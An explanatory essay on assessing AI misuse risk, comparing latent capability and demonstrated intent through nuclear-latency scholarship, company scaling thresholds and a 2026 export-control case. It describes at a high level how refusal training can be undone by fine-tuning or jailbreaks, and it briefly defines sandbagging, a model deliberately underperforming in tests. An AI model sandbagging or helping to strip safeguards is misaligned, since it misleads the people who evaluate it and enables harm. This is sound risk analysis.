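# Latent capability and demonstrated intent in judging misuse risk from AI models

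## Capability, intent and the time between them

Misuse risk is the chance that someone will use an AI model to cause deliberate harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon. Analysts call that person, group or state a threat actor. Part of the evidence about this risk concerns what the model does now, and what it refuses to do but might do after cleverer prompting, better tools or more training. The rest concerns whether anyone wants to do the harm. Analysts disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Some would judge a model by the most harmful thing anyone could get it to do, others by the actors who would plausibly try to misuse it. Still others would combine the two and add an estimate of how long the misuse would take to prepare.

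### A drug-discovery model turned around

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Spiez Laboratory invited the company in 2020 to give a talk on how such software might be misused. Spiez is the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The invitation led to a short paper in 2022 by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive. The four write on its opening page, which Ekins reproduces in his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

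The company's software, MegaSyn, generates candidate molecules and scores them. It normally raises a molecule's score for acting on the intended target in the body and lowers it for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, on the company's own hardware, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

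Scientific American reported that the team stopped there, without narrowing the list further or testing anything on it, and wondered whether running the program at all had crossed a line. The team withheld details of the method from the paper, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

Commentators disagree about how alarming the result was. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the reversal was obvious to anyone in the field and estimated that it took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. On this view, a list of molecules is far from a weapon: the models cannot reliably judge whether a compound is practical to make, a weapon has to meet physical requirements unrelated to toxicity, and states that want nerve agents already have effective ones. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational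 drug design, the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but it remains unknown whether any particular molecule was as poisonous as predicted, since nobody made one.

The software in this case had a harmful capability, but the team lacked the intent, or aim to cause harm, that usually accompanies it. The capability was there all along, because finding toxic molecules takes the same knowledge as avoiding them. A technology that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual-use. An outsider could not have learned the team's intent from the output, because a defence laboratory, a drug company or a poisoner might have the same file of nerve agents. Others can only infer intent from words, conduct and circumstances. The invitation, the decision to stop and the publication were the evidence that this team meant no harm.

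The six-hour figure describes one team that already had a working model and, by its members' account, decades of experience in computational drug discovery. A newcomer would have needed longer, perhaps much longer, and the six hours did not include the laboratory work that von Csefalvay had in mind. The time needed to repurpose a system means little unless the reader knows who is repurposing it, what they start with and what counts as finished.

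### From perceived threat to nuclear latency

The distinction between capability and intent is much older than AI. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer, writing about arms races, offered a formula for how governments come to see one another as dangerous:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Both terms on the right are an observer's estimates, so their product measures perceived threat, which may differ from the actual danger. Because the terms are multiplied rather than added, the product is zero if either estimate is zero, however large the other. Singer's formula therefore gives a score of zero to the Raleigh team and to a furious man with no weapon and no way to get one. Whether risk behaves like a product is contested, especially where the estimate of intent is little better than a guess.

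The formula leaves out time, although capability and intent change at very different speeds. A government can change its mind in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to build a uranium enrichment plant. In a 2004 speech, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that some estimates put the number of countries with the know-how to build nuclear weapons at 40 or more. If those countries also had the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode, the rest of the world would be "relying primarily on the continued good intentions of these countries", and he warned that intentions can change quickly.

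Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its present level of technology if it chose to do so. The last clause matters most because it assumes the state has already decided, leaving a question about engineering and organisation that researchers can study without knowing the state's intentions.

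Latent nuclear capability has proved harder to study than to define. Sagan reviewed the attempts to measure it and found that many measured the wrong things. One family of datasets scored states on general industrial indicators such as steel, nitric acid and car production. By that method, North Korea ranked below Trinidad and Tobago and still lacked full latent capability in 2001, five years before it tested a bomb. The scores left out fissile material, which no state can build a bomb without and which North Korea was already known to have.

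Technical studies did better by concentrating on the material, though their answers vary with the starting point and with how fast the state is assumed to work. In 1977, a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that nine states with full access to fissile material would need one year to build a weapon, fifteen states with a reactor but no separated material would need four, and everyone else would need six or more. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues divided a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and estimated that it would take about six and a half years at a normal pace and five in a crash programme. Sagan objects that both studies used American experience as their model, and so assumed a competence and a political consensus that many governments lack. Egypt's programme in the 1960s stayed small partly because its head was an ally of President Nasser's chief rival.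 Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably "a chimera", because two states with the same technical capability will take different lengths of time.

Sagan's version keeps capability and intent separate, but others include motive in the measure. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a research project at Texas A&M University, defines latency as an effective time that reflects how badly a state wants the bomb and what it will spend. The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* likewise recommends that arms control negotiators adopt a definition that covers both capability and intent. This makes sense for forecasting when a given state will have a weapon. But if the estimate drops from five years to two, a reader of the combined number cannot tell whether the state has installed new centrifuges or has a new president, and the two call for quite different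 responses.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, of which 10 went on to acquire them. The threshold for inclusion was generous, since a single plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel was enough, even at laboratory scale. The other 21 countries did not acquire bombs, but nearly a third is still a worrying rate for such a destructive weapon. The figure does not carry over readily to AI, where the potential actors include private individuals who are not subject to treaties or inspections.

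Some states that hold back from building a nuclear weapon still hedge, meaning they keep one within reach without deciding to build it, usually by developing civilian technology that would shorten the path. Hedging alone may benefit a state. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that states with latent capacity were less likely to become targets in military disputes, and Fuhrmann argues in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) that a state may deter others by making them believe it could build a bomb at any moment. Hedging also makes intent hard to estimate, because a state may not have settled on one. Sagan takes up the historian Itty Abraham's suggestion that some governments are better described as ambivalent than as secretive, because their leaders are undecided or disagree with each other. A chapter in the Wilson Center's *Nuclear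 Latency and Hedging* (2019) faults earlier research for neglecting the ways a state can appear to be seeking a weapon when it has no such motive.

Iran became the standard example. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, by Levite and Dalton, quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who compared the nuclear programme to a car. He said that a car needs a chassis, an engine and a gearbox, and that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each with its own purpose. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, described much the same capabilities and called Iran a "threshold state" that was very close to a weapon if it chose to have one. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed to Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent, far above what ordinary power reactors use.

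There was a good deal of agreement about the parts, then, but none about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which a more accurate count of centrifuges would not have settled. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Less than three months later the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified air strikes by saying that Iran had begun turning its enriched uranium into weapons.

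### What it is for a model to have a capability

People roughly agree on what it means for a state to be "able to build a bomb." "Able" needs a more careful definition for an AI model, because the models most people use can write fluently about chemistry but will refuse to discuss some of it.

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, the model uses these weights to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is, and it writes by producing one fragment after another. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. They then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to shift the weights slightly towards some desired behaviour.

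A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. One example is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its scores to adjust the original model so that it is more likely to refuse politely than to give harmful instructions. Developers can also add safeguards outside the model's weights, such as filters on inputs and outputs or bans on abusive accounts.

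Whether a model has a capability is partly a philosophical question. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A model "tries" to do something, in their sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They do not suppose that the model has a will.

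The word "reliably" in the definition excludes luck, since a program that outputs random words will eventually give a correct answer to any question. The condition about trying excludes coincidence. If a user orders a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Harding and Sharadin propose detecting this by altering the input. If the model is really adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

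The condition does a second job, and this one bears directly on misuse. It separates failing from not attempting. For any task at which a model succeeds only by trying, the rate at which a tester sees success breaks down as follows:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(success, given that it tries)

Suppose a model declines 95 out of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other five correctly. A tester who counts refusals as failures will report a success rate of 5 per cent. Harding and Sharadin would score only the five attempts, for a success rate of 100 per cent, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. The equation also helps distinguish the effects of different techniques. Showing a model a few worked examples mostly makes it more likely to attempt the right task, while getting it to reason step by step improves its chance of success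 once it makes the attempt.

Refusal training, on their account, lowers the first factor but leaves the second unchanged for most capabilities. Their first reason is that it makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. Second, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, even when done without harmful intent. Third, suitably worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, get around it without changing the weights, which would be impossible if refusal training had destroyed the knowledge.

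That is a strong case against reading refusal as inability, but it applies only to training that discourages a behaviour. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, and a model that never learned how to do something has no latent ability to do it. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge a hard case. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could ever induce an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest an amendment requiring that the model be able to make the attempt in practice. A perfect filter is an easier case because the system of model plus filter lacks the ability while the model itself keeps it, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable.

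Whether a filter stays in place depends on who holds the model's weights. A company that serves a model over the internet controls the software around it, including any filter. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter it out of the developer's sight and remove the filter.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, however hard those conditions are to find. That is too broad for estimating misuse, since a prompt that would take a thousand experts a decade to discover is no practical danger. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because enough of it could turn almost any model into almost any other. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, but they add that if very little computing is enough to produce the behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original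 model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computing required might serve as a measure of how inaccessible the ability was.

In judging misuse risk, a latent capability is something a model does not do as deployed but that someone could make it do with a stated amount of time, money, skill and access. Without those limits, the term would cover nearly everything. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers do some of this before release, and a determined actor may do more. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability testers measured and the ability such an actor could obtain from the same model. It can arise because the testers ran out of time or ideas, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

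Reactivation time is how long a given actor needs to restore a capability that safeguards block or that developers have removed. It corresponds to latency in states, and measured values vary greatly with the safeguard and the actor. Response time is how long it takes someone able to stop the actor to notice and act. A reactivation time of a week is reassuring if somebody is watching and can intervene within a day, but not if the work happens on a private computer.

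Neither measure of time shows what the actor achieves in the end. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and leave the second for other work. The usual measure of the second is uplift, which is how much more an actor accomplishes with the model than with other available means, such as textbooks, search engines and knowledgeable friends.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

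People who study AI models can learn from nuclear latency to ask how long something would take before asking whether anyone will do it. Nuclear latency is much less useful as a guide to the numbers.

The most obvious difference is that model weights are easily copied, whereas each country on Fuhrmann and Tkach's list had to build or buy its own plant. If one skilled person strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result, reactivation time for everyone else falls to the time it takes to download the file. Reactivation time therefore depends on the most skilled person willing to share their work, which an estimate based on the typical actor's skill would miss.

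AI models also have no equivalent of fissile material for inspectors to count. Sagan's main criticism of the industrial datasets was that they ignored this material, the one scarce substance every bomb needs. Its scarcity also gives inspectors something to look for. Training a large model from scratch takes a great many specialised chips, which a government could in principle track, but altering a finished model can take a tiny fraction of that number. Some physical bottlenecks remain for chemical and biological weapons, but they are in laboratories and supply chains rather than in the model.

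The last difficulty is telling harmful work from ordinary work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who study arms control, describe dual-use technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. In a highly integrated industry, an inspector checking one thing will see many others. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. The building around a fermenter may also be full of commercial secrets.

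Vaynman and Volpe rate the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, since the same enrichment plant can feed a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is poorly integrated with the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little else from visiting nuclear facilities, and states have been willing to admit them. Vaynman and Volpe found that attempts at arms control nearly always failed for technologies that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons.

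General-purpose AI models look like an extreme case of that second kind. A poisoner's request may read the same as one from a student trying to understand a toxin, and switching from one use to the other requires no new equipment. The models are also used in schools, hospitals, banks and software firms. Anyone checking a developer's servers for misuse would have to read through ordinary customers' homework, source code and medical worries, and a copy running on someone's own machine would leave no record on those servers.

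## The case for judging risk by what a model could be made to do

If a poisoner's request can look like a student's, one response is to judge the model rather than the user's intent. Supporters of this capability-first view ask what a determined person could get out of a model and set precautions to match, even if no such person has been found.

### The argument and where it holds

Outsiders can learn little about intent, which is the first reason to judge risk by what a model could be made to do. Someone planning an attack has good reason to hide it, and a user may form such a plan years after opening an account. ElBaradei's warning that intentions can change applies to individuals as much as to states, and individuals are harder to monitor because they lack institutions, such as a foreign ministry, that intelligence agencies can watch.

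Then there is the number of users. Suppose that each of N users has the same small chance p of wanting to cause mass harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the chance p that a given user intends harm is one in ten million. A service with 300 million users would have about 30 such users on average, and the chance of having none is effectively zero. For a group that size, the intent term in Singer's formula stays near its maximum, so nearly all the variation in threat comes from capability. This conclusion depends on the figures, which are only illustrative. If p were one in ten billion, the chance of even one such user would be about 3 per cent. Nobody has a reliable value of p for people who want to start an epidemic. It is much safer to assume that some users will intend fraud or computer intrusion, which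 many people already commit, than that some will intend mass murder.

Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can close a user's account. It therefore has to consider everyone who might want the weights in later years, and tools for altering them that do not exist yet.

Finally, developers can test a model's capability before release, with the safeguards switched off, but they cannot test intent in the same way because most of the model's future users have not started using it. Analysts also cannot simply list the plots to guard against. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that many catastrophic risks from advanced AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved. That is a reason to measure what the model can do instead of guessing at plots, although testers can only test for dangers that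 somebody has thought of.

How well these premises hold depends on who controls the model.

| Premise | Open-weight model | Model served online | Model kept inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent is hidden and can change | Holds: the developer never sees the user | Holds in part: the developer sees requests and can ban accounts | Weaker: the company can vet and log its staff |
| Some user will have harmful intent | Holds if enough people download it | Holds for a public service, less for vetted customers | Doubtful for a small team |
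| Release cannot be undone | Holds | Fails: the developer can switch the model off | Fails unless someone steals the weights |
| Capability can be tested first | Holds if testers also try fine-tuning | Holds | Holds if testing comes before internal use |

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which are likely to drive many of the non-existential risks of violence by non-state actors, according to an article in War on the Rocks. OpenAI accepted much of the reasoning in 2025, when it fine-tuned an open-weight model for harmful tasks before deciding to release it.

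The premise about permanence fails for models served online because the developer can withdraw them, although it cannot take back answers they have already given. The developer can also collect some evidence of users' intent. For example, Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

A few hundred employees are unlikely to include a would-be mass murderer, but many more people than that can have access to a company's internal models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Companies may also reserve their most capable models for internal use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model more capable than anything Anthropic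 was then selling.

### Who reasons this way

People who study terrorism often come to the capability-first view through the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the cult to argue that similar groups could do far more damage with AI guidance on designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading it. The cult already had the intent. On this reading, a lack of specialised knowledge and resources limited such groups, and a capable model could supply much of the knowledge.

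The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* treats capability as the upper limit of the threat. How much of that capability a terrorist can use depends on how readily the model complies, so the paper tests refusals, which developers can improve between releases. It also asks whether anyone should release a model that combines dangerous latent capability with weak guardrails. This question is pressing for open-weight models because users control the guardrails.

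In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They imagine that the attack has already happened and look for its causes in specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments over a model's life, so much of the prevention depends on people other than the attacker. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. The predictions are useful because capability-first arguments mostly concern attacks that have not happened, which makes the arguments easy to keep believing whatever the evidence.

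### Thresholds in company policies

The large developers have built much of this reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, rested on what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The upper threshold concerns new weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars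 and help from recent PhDs, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a similar pair of levels. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the one for weapons of mass destruction if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm.

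All three companies include an actor in their definitions, but they describe that actor only by skill and resources and assume the motive. This makes the thresholds testable, because a developer can recruit volunteers with a biology degree but not terrorists.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the assumption in a full threat model. It starts from the fact that individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, for motives that may never become known. AI could raise such people from novices to experts. Anthropic concedes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare, with limited casualties, but argues that one successful pandemic would do so much harm that the expected harm is substantial even at a low rate of attempts. It adds that such an attack might come without early warning and that defences against it are hard to build. The argument relies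 on a small probability of an enormous loss, so it can hold even if there are few would-be attackers, but only if the rate of attempts is well above zero. Anthropic does not estimate that rate.

Anthropic sets its priorities by the same reasoning. It concentrates on biological threats with pandemic potential because attackers using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, and the authorities could detect some of them along the way. It leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of the analysis because access to materials limits those threats more than knowledge does.

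Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average, participants using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those using the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, or about 2.5 times the control score. Every plan still contained critical failures. The Opus 4 result was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times the control score, but the company applied stricter protections to Opus 4 because, on all the evidence, Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for them. Sonnet 4 stayed under baseline protections.

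Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold often means making a judgement under uncertainty. Anthropic admits that it cannot easily tell from its test results how much a model would help a real attacker over months, partly because it does not know how skilled the attacker would be. The upper threshold has also become harder to judge. In its 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding for the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests for this threshold with third parties and run more trials with human participants. It is sound to assume that tests can measure what a novice could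 do with a known agent, but less so that they can measure what a team of experts might invent.

The "then" half of the if-then commitment has also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to at least its stricter protections, called ASL-3, once a model reaches the weapons thresholds. But it now only recommends, for the whole industry, that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Some of those recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. Its reason for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead.

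Critics also worry about the "if" half. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the change would track the threat more closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new wording focuses too narrowly on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act cautiously when an obviously risky model stays technically below it. This may lead to sensible decisions, but outsiders cannot rely much on a threshold that developers change when a model reaches it.

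### Rules that test capability

Governments have also written latent capability into rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. One listed example was making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

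The word "easily" was a weakness because the order did not specify how much money or expertise a modification could take and still count as easy. Officials also had no agreed capability test, so as an interim measure the order applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These operations are simple to count, but their number is a rough guide to what a model can help someone do with a virus.

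The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, partly addresses this gap. Its 2025 text asks developers of the most advanced models to match, in their tests, the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage. A developer worried about a lone amateur can stop after modest effort, while one worried about a state's hackers has to try much harder. The assumed attacker only determines how much effort the tests require, so the developer still does not need to know whether any such person wants to attack.

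### The export-control action of June 2026

The US government's action against two Anthropic models shows how a real decision can confuse what a model can do with who might use it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. According to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that those safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon's chief executive took the matter to senior officials. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

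Lutnick cited both what the models can do and who might use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and depends on what the technology is. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, named China and Russia among those countries.

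However, the order's reach makes sense only if it was based on the model's capability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters have usually required licences for dealings with specific parties. This one covered every foreign national in the world, including those Anthropic employs. An administration official told Axios, as Nolan reports, that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first.

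There was little public evidence about the actor. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Officials may have had secret intelligence. If they did not, they based the order largely on what the model could be made to do and added an actor to satisfy the statute.

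Officials then relaxed the order, partly based on who the users were. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. At the end of the month he withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. That commitment concerns how the company guards the models and does not reduce what they can do.

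### Whether the standard condemns every model

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which protests the directive, contains the main objection to the capability-first view. The company said it knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that the government had described only a narrow one. It said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any jailbreak. Applying this standard generally, it argued, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Four members of Congress pressed a similar point in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability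 and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

The objection applies to other models too, since any model that is good at chemistry contains some information about poisons, and any model that is good at programming can find weaknesses in programs. If latent danger is enough to condemn a model, regulators must condemn every useful one. If they are unwilling to do that, they cannot use this standard to decide which models to allow.

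Defenders can reply that regulators could judge danger by domain rather than in general. They can set a threshold for each domain, such as help for novices with known biological weapons, and state how much effort a tester may spend on reaching it. Anthropic's decisions show that such a threshold can distinguish between models. In February 2026 the company kept Opus 4.6 and three others under its stricter protections and left Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and its older models under the baseline. Some tests do not separate the two groups. On a set of multiple-choice virology questions, every model Anthropic reported on, including those under the baseline, beat the human experts' average of 22 per cent, so a regulator who used that score as the cut-off would classify all of them as dangerous.

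The other part of the reply is to compare a model with what people can already get. The trial with an internet-only group does this directly, and Anthropic relies on the same principle when it complains that rival models could find the same flaws. Analysts call the difference marginal risk. Its size depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes every model now on the market, each release makes the next one look harmless, and capability can rise a long way without any model crossing a risk threshold. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for novel weapons by comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But as models improve, more and more of them will cross a threshold measured against a fixed baseline, and the all-or-none problem will return a few years later.

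For biological weapons, the reply seems good enough, at least for now, because most users never need detailed help with a pathogen and a developer can restrict it with tolerable disruption to users. Cybersecurity is much harder. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and people who defend computer systems ask for the same thing every day.

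## The case for judging risk by who would do harm

Attackers and defenders may ask a model for the same thing, so supporters of the actor-first view want analysts to look beyond the request and ask who might want to do harm, how many such people there are and how they usually go about it. In their view, a model's capability is a concern only if some plausible threat actor would gain from it.

### From many users to few attackers

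The capability-first argument relies on large numbers, such as the illustrative 30 users out of 300 million who want to cause mass harm. An actor-first analyst can accept that figure and still ask how many of the 30 would ever carry out the kind of attack people fear:

expected attacks = N × p × a × m × s

Here N × p is the number of users who want to cause mass harm, a is the share of them who act on that wish, m is the share of those who choose the weapon in question over a simpler one, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose that one in ten acts, one in twenty of those tries to make a biological weapon, and one in ten of those succeeds. The expected number of attacks from the 30 users is then 0.015. These shares, like the 30, are illustrative, but they show how a sizeable group of people who want to cause mass harm can produce very few attacks.

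The historical record fits this pattern. In 2022 Derrick Tin, Pardis Sabeti and Gregory Ciottone searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents and found 33 between 1970 and 2019, out of roughly 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds, or about one in 6,000. Those 33 attacks killed nine people and injured 806, and most of the injuries came from food poisoning that a religious group caused in Oregon in 1984. By comparison, one man with a rented lorry killed 86 people in a few minutes in Nice in 2016.

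Terrorists have used chemical weapons more often, though the most persistent user was not a typical group. IHS Conflict Monitor, a research service, counted at least 52 chemical attacks by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and late 2016, when the group governed cities and had laboratories and industrial stocks. Al-Qaeda funded chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use the results.

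More groups may want such weapons than these counts suggest. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in an October 2026 speech that many terrorists "would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have not found them easy to get (LBC, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). If that difficulty has kept the numbers down, a model that reduces it could raise both m and s. A fivefold rise in each would multiply the expected number of attacks by 25, to about 0.4 in the example above. Past rates are a better guide where people's tastes and habits kept the numbers low, because a chatbot is less likely to change those.

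Several terrorism researchers expect AI to change terrorism fairly little. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools and exploit them opportunistically, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, in a study of the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, found that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

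### What a request leaves out

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument for looking beyond the model. They consider phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, and the harmful part may be a link that the user adds afterwards.

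A model can respond to the purpose a user states, but it usually can't check whether that purpose is real. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how extremists use technology, showed this problem in a pilot test of 27 models. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when users stated a harmful aim, and with 42 per cent when users asked for the same technical content but said it was for research.

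Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should sit downstream of the model, where someone tries to use its output. For phishing, that means spam filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, one such point is the purchase of synthetic DNA. British guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers screen both customers and orders, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A supplier can examine a name, a delivery address and an order, which is much more information than a chat provides. However, the guidance is voluntary, so an attacker can look for a supplier who ignores it. Downstream defences also take time to build, and people who favour them can also support checks on models. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the US government review the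 most concerning biological models before release.

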